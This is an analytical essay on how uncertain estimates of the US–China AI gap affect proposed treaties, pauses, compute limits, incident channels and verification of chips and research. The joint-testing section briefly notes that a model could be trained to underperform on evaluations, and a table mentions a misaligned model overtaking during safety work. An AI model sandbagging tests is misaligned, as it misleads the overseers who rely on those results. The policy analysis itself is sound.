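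The draft depends on how far behind the countries outside the coalition are, and on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If that requirement fell sixfold a year, then in two years a training run at the limit could achieve what takes 36 × 10²⁴ operations today, more than Kimi K3 used. A limit on compute would therefore not be enough without the ban on research. The treaty would also let people keep using existing models, so America would keep its better models and its larger stock of chips. China could reasonably see that as a permanent disadvantage.

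Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" depends least on the gap. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Countries can accept such duties whether they are ahead or behind. But the compact would achieve little without the United States and China, the two countries closest to the danger Burnham describes, AI that improves itself without human direction. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

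### The Washington summit

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. On the opening day, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the best American models about six months ahead of China's. They warned that the relationship between the two countries is more complicated than this figure suggests, and that this makes agreement on safety harder. For example, America has better chips, but its public is much less enthusiastic about AI. In a survey they cite, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

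There were other estimates of the gap. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reported that American officials put it at three to eight months, and that industry leaders increasingly called the two countries neck and neck. Trump had spoken of a year or more. American leaders reached the same conclusion whichever estimate they preferred. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China" (The Standard, *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit*, 2026). Before the meeting, Trump said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The six-month estimate was part of the public argument about slowing down, but there is no sign that either side used it as a term of negotiation.

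Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes from the Trump–Xi summit, has two items on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet has the same two items but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Neither item limits what a laboratory may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

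The presidents could agree on these items because none of them affects the lead. An incident channel would be useful whatever the size of the gap. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, regardless of whose models were better. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Both countries have reason to fear these threats too. Advanced chips, which do affect the lead, were not open to negotiation. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them "the crown jewels of American technology" and central to staying ahead (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks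 With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not settle the dispute over chips either. The United States had announced its rule on rented compute three days earlier. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gave no details, and no official text has confirmed it. That week Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the leader hands over older technology and stays ahead, except that Trump did not ask for any restraint in return.

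### China's official position

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. These principles are China's official basis for objecting to agreements that preserve another country's lead, although the document does not explicitly mention such agreements.

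The initiative does not oppose safety limits in general, since it also calls for AI to remain under human control. Xi repeated that demand in Washington and again in Shenzhen, where he asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's stated principles have stayed much the same while the gap has changed a good deal. In October 2023 China had no model as good as GPT-4, and by autumn 2026 it was six or seven months behind.

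The Foreign Ministry's tone has varied more. Before the Washington summit, it responded to the American debate about AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Afterwards it called the new dialogue an important pathway and asked for a central role for the United Nations. There may be more concern in private. In September China's minister of state security warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning reflected thinking inside Xi's government. But Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Standard, described a deep Chinese suspicion that any talks on restraint are "just going to be a trap" to slow China down.

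On these principles, China would probably find a common ceiling easier to accept than a freeze. A ceiling at or above the American frontier would let Chinese laboratories catch up before it stopped them, whereas a freeze would fix each country at its present level. Amodei's combination of slower development and tighter chip controls would be the hardest for China to accept, since China would have to tolerate a lead that America is trying to lengthen.

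| Proposal | Assumed gap | Who must be ahead | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers that do not sign are months behind | The companies that sign | An outsider passes the limit before safeguards are ready |
| Amodei's waiting periods and chip controls | Several months, with chips as a main cause | America and its allies | The waits use up the lead, and chip controls do not restore it |
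| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | About two months, during very fast progress | One American project | A misaligned Chinese model overtakes during the safety work |
| MIRI's halt | Countries outside the coalition are far from superintelligence | The coalition, relative to outsiders | A country outside the ban builds it |
| Manchester Compact | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

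## Can an agreement survive a wrong or changing estimate?

OpenAI's common limits and Amodei's waiting periods both assume that outsiders are months behind, so a bad estimate of the gap could undo either plan. Early in the Cold War, American analysts badly underestimated the Soviet bomb programme and then badly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

### Two wrong estimates of Soviet strength

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" one (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). They gave the mid-1953 date again in September, three days before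 President Truman announced the test (National Security Archive). That date implied that the Soviet Union was 96 months behind America, when the true lag was 49 months.

The analysts had reasoned mainly from inputs. The Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore, America and Britain had secured the foreign supplies, and export controls covered the equipment for processing it. But a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, when America made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys over this evidence and concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore. They did not know that it was mining deposits in the Urals. Anyone who judges Chinese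 AI mainly by China's shortage of chips risks the same mistake, though models that anyone can download are much better evidence than the CIA had.

The missile estimates erred the other way. In August 1958 American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) revised this in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50, partly because Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive. The true number was four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, so even the low end of the revised range was more than twice the true number.

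*The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (Arms Control Association) explains that part of the missile gap error came from comparing the number of missiles analysts projected the Soviet Union could build with the number America planned to build. The CIA (1975) later called the problem an information gap, which agents, intercepted messages and photographs closed in late 1961. *Of myths and missiles* (Day) reports that the first successful spy satellite reduced the uncertainty in August 1960, but definitive proof took another year. The correction came four years after the scare began, whereas AI capability gaps can halve or double within a year.

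### Four designs and what each has to measure

Agreements differ in how much they depend on such estimates.

| Design | What governments must measure | How precisely | Who gains from a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratios | Each country's total stock, such as chips | Closely, because each allowance depends on the others | Before signing, a country that overstates its stock; afterwards, one that hides part of it |
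| Equal absolute limits | The compute behind each training run, or each model's ability | Within a small factor for compute, more closely for ability | Developers near the limit, at first mostly the leader's |
| Conditional commitments | One model's result on an agreed test | Closely, near the level that triggers the commitment | A developer that makes its model look weaker |
| Incident reports | What happened | Roughly | A country with an embarrassing failure or a secret ability to hide |

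The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the best-known fixed ratio, limiting the battleship tonnage of America, Britain and Japan in the proportion 5:5:3 and giving France and Italy less. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had also proposed a ten-year halt to building battleships, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. Japanese naval officers wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. In return, America and Britain accepted limits on fortifying their Pacific bases, which left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues. Japan's chief delegate also saw an advantage in shrinking the American fleet by treaty, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

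American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegates' instructions, so the Americans knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept (the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* describes the operation). The NSA says the intercepts were of mixed importance, so they may not have changed the result much.

The limits lasted until 1936. They did not cover the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese officers had resented their country's lower ratio from the start, and Japan eventually refused to accept it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this did not alarm American and British leaders, because they expected to win any new naval race. The treaty failed because Japan rejected its lower rank, rather than because of poor measurement, since everyone could count battleships.

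An AI treaty could not set a ratio of capabilities, because ratios between scores on the Epoch and Arena scales are meaningless. A ratio of chips would make sense, but ChinaTalk's April estimate of Chinese compute ranged from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. If the rest counted as American, a treaty that froze the existing ratio could set it anywhere from about 3:1 to 10:1 in America's favour.

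Setting the same limit for every country doesn't require an estimate of who is ahead. The leader reaches the limit first, and the follower can keep advancing until it gets there too. But the right limit is hard to choose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found four that set a maximum for training compute. The maximums ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's researchers chose the lowest figure, though they write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that they would prefer to limit models by capability. Their draft lets officials adjust the compute limits as algorithms improve.

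Small errors in measuring compute matter little compared with gains in efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a twofold error equals less than five months of progress. Developers can also gain capability without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: giving a finished model more compute per problem, distilling another model, and fine-tuning (further training), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Distillation would help the follower most, so equal limits on compute need not limit capability equally.

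Conditional commitments take effect when a model reaches an agreed level, so they do not require a comparison between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing new frontier models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the result was unacceptable, the developer would have to fix the problem before releasing the model widely.

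A commitment triggered by the gap itself would be much more fragile. If America promised to stay paused until Chinese models came within six months of American ones, the end of the pause would depend on which test was used, because AISI's two hacking tests put GLM-5.2 on opposite sides of that line. The promise would also give China a reason to hide its best model, and American companies that wanted to resume work a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

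Incident reports require an agreed definition of an incident but no estimate of the gap. Advance notice of large training runs would reveal more than incident reports. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which America and China would declare such runs and let each other monitor them, without limiting capability. Even this agreement depends on beliefs about the gap, because a country that expects its small lead to become permanent would rather keep its plans secret.

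### A seven-month pause when the lead is uncertain

Using a lead for safety work depends on the estimate more than any of these designs do. Suppose American developers pause for seven months because they believe China is seven months behind, and Chinese developers advance as fast as America did through the same capability levels. If China was actually ten months behind, America still leads by three months when the pause ends. If China was only four months behind, it catches up after four months and is three months ahead when the pause ends.

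At the recent rate of progress, three months is about 3.5 points on the Epoch index. The uncertainty in a single Chinese model's score has often been about as large, so America might not know that it had lost its lead. It could guard against this by pausing for only four months, but if the true lag was ten months, it would give up six months of possible safety work.

The calculation changes if the follower relies on copying, because a leader that has stopped soon offers nothing new to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances at speed a through its own research and also closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month by learning from the leader. Let u = δG/a, the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

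catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When copying supplies half of the follower's progress, u is 1 and catching up takes about 1.4 times the lag. When it supplies four-fifths, u is 4 and catching up takes twice the lag.

| Share of progress from copying | Months to catch up if the lag is 4 | If it is 7 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Half | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Four-fifths | 8 | 14.1 | 20.1 |

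If the true lag is four months, America loses its lead during a seven-month pause unless well over half of China's progress comes from copying. In Gan's main example that share is 81 per cent, but Gan derived the figure from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months rather than measuring it. The formula also assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up. In another of Gan's examples, a follower six months behind has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. Its research accelerates, and it catches up in 4.4 months.

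A correct estimate can also become useless during a pause that both countries observe. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's models had improved. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later. The times depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, but more chips would shorten the catch-up time under any similar assumptions. A long pause would therefore also need limits on chip stocks, or inspections that became faster over time.

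### What inspectors could and could not see

Large data centres are hard to hide. About 10,000 H100 chips draw ten megawatts, and their cooling equipment usually stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

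Sales records show more than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because searching for secret data centres looks very difficult.

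Plan A, a proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, would have America and China monitor each other's chips and pause at the level of top human experts. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, almost four times as many as Huawei's Horinger data centre holds. Rodriguez and Cox report the group's answer that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This argument is good while the open projects are advancing but weaker once they have paused.

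Efficiency gains are much harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers still need large clusters to test them. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and AI systems that check a laboratory's code for forbidden research.

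Efficiency gains would also make forbidden training runs easier to hide. If a dangerous run takes 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, 10,000 will be enough in 15 months. *The Closing Window* gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year, at which the same drop would take 25 months or seven months respectively. A treaty that relied on satellites to detect such runs might therefore work for only a year or two.

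Inspectors also cannot confirm that a country has deleted a model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. Governments may also keep inspectors out of military data centres, even those that contain nothing forbidden.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check what large clusters are doing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They conclude that a determined government could probably get round the technical methods until engineers solve several open problems. The other three methods are available now, but nobody knows how often they would catch a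 violation.

Even with better instruments, countries would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and America asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Daley also warns that better analysis could make countries less willing to share data, because AI could infer military or commercial secrets from seemingly harmless records of chip use.

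### Joint testing by several governments

Joint tests could give both sides the same results to argue about. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes making such assessments routine among allies. Ten governments, including Britain and the United States, already share testing methods through an international network. Joint publication might also make results harder to withhold. American officials tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

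The same article shows why China would be wary. It recommends using the results to justify restrictions on Chinese models and calls for action to "degrade" China's AI developers. China does not belong to the network, and its companies would have little reason to hand unreleased models to testers whose findings could shut them out of foreign markets. A developer could also submit a model weaker than its best or train one to do badly on the test.

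For both countries to trust a measure, Chinese institutes would have to help choose the tests and run them on American models too. American companies would then face the same risk of exposing their secrets. There is a precedent for starting with the methods. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before these became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley suggests similar joint trials for AI, in much shorter cycles. American and Chinese testers could begin with old open-weight models, which hold no secrets, and check whether they get the same scores.
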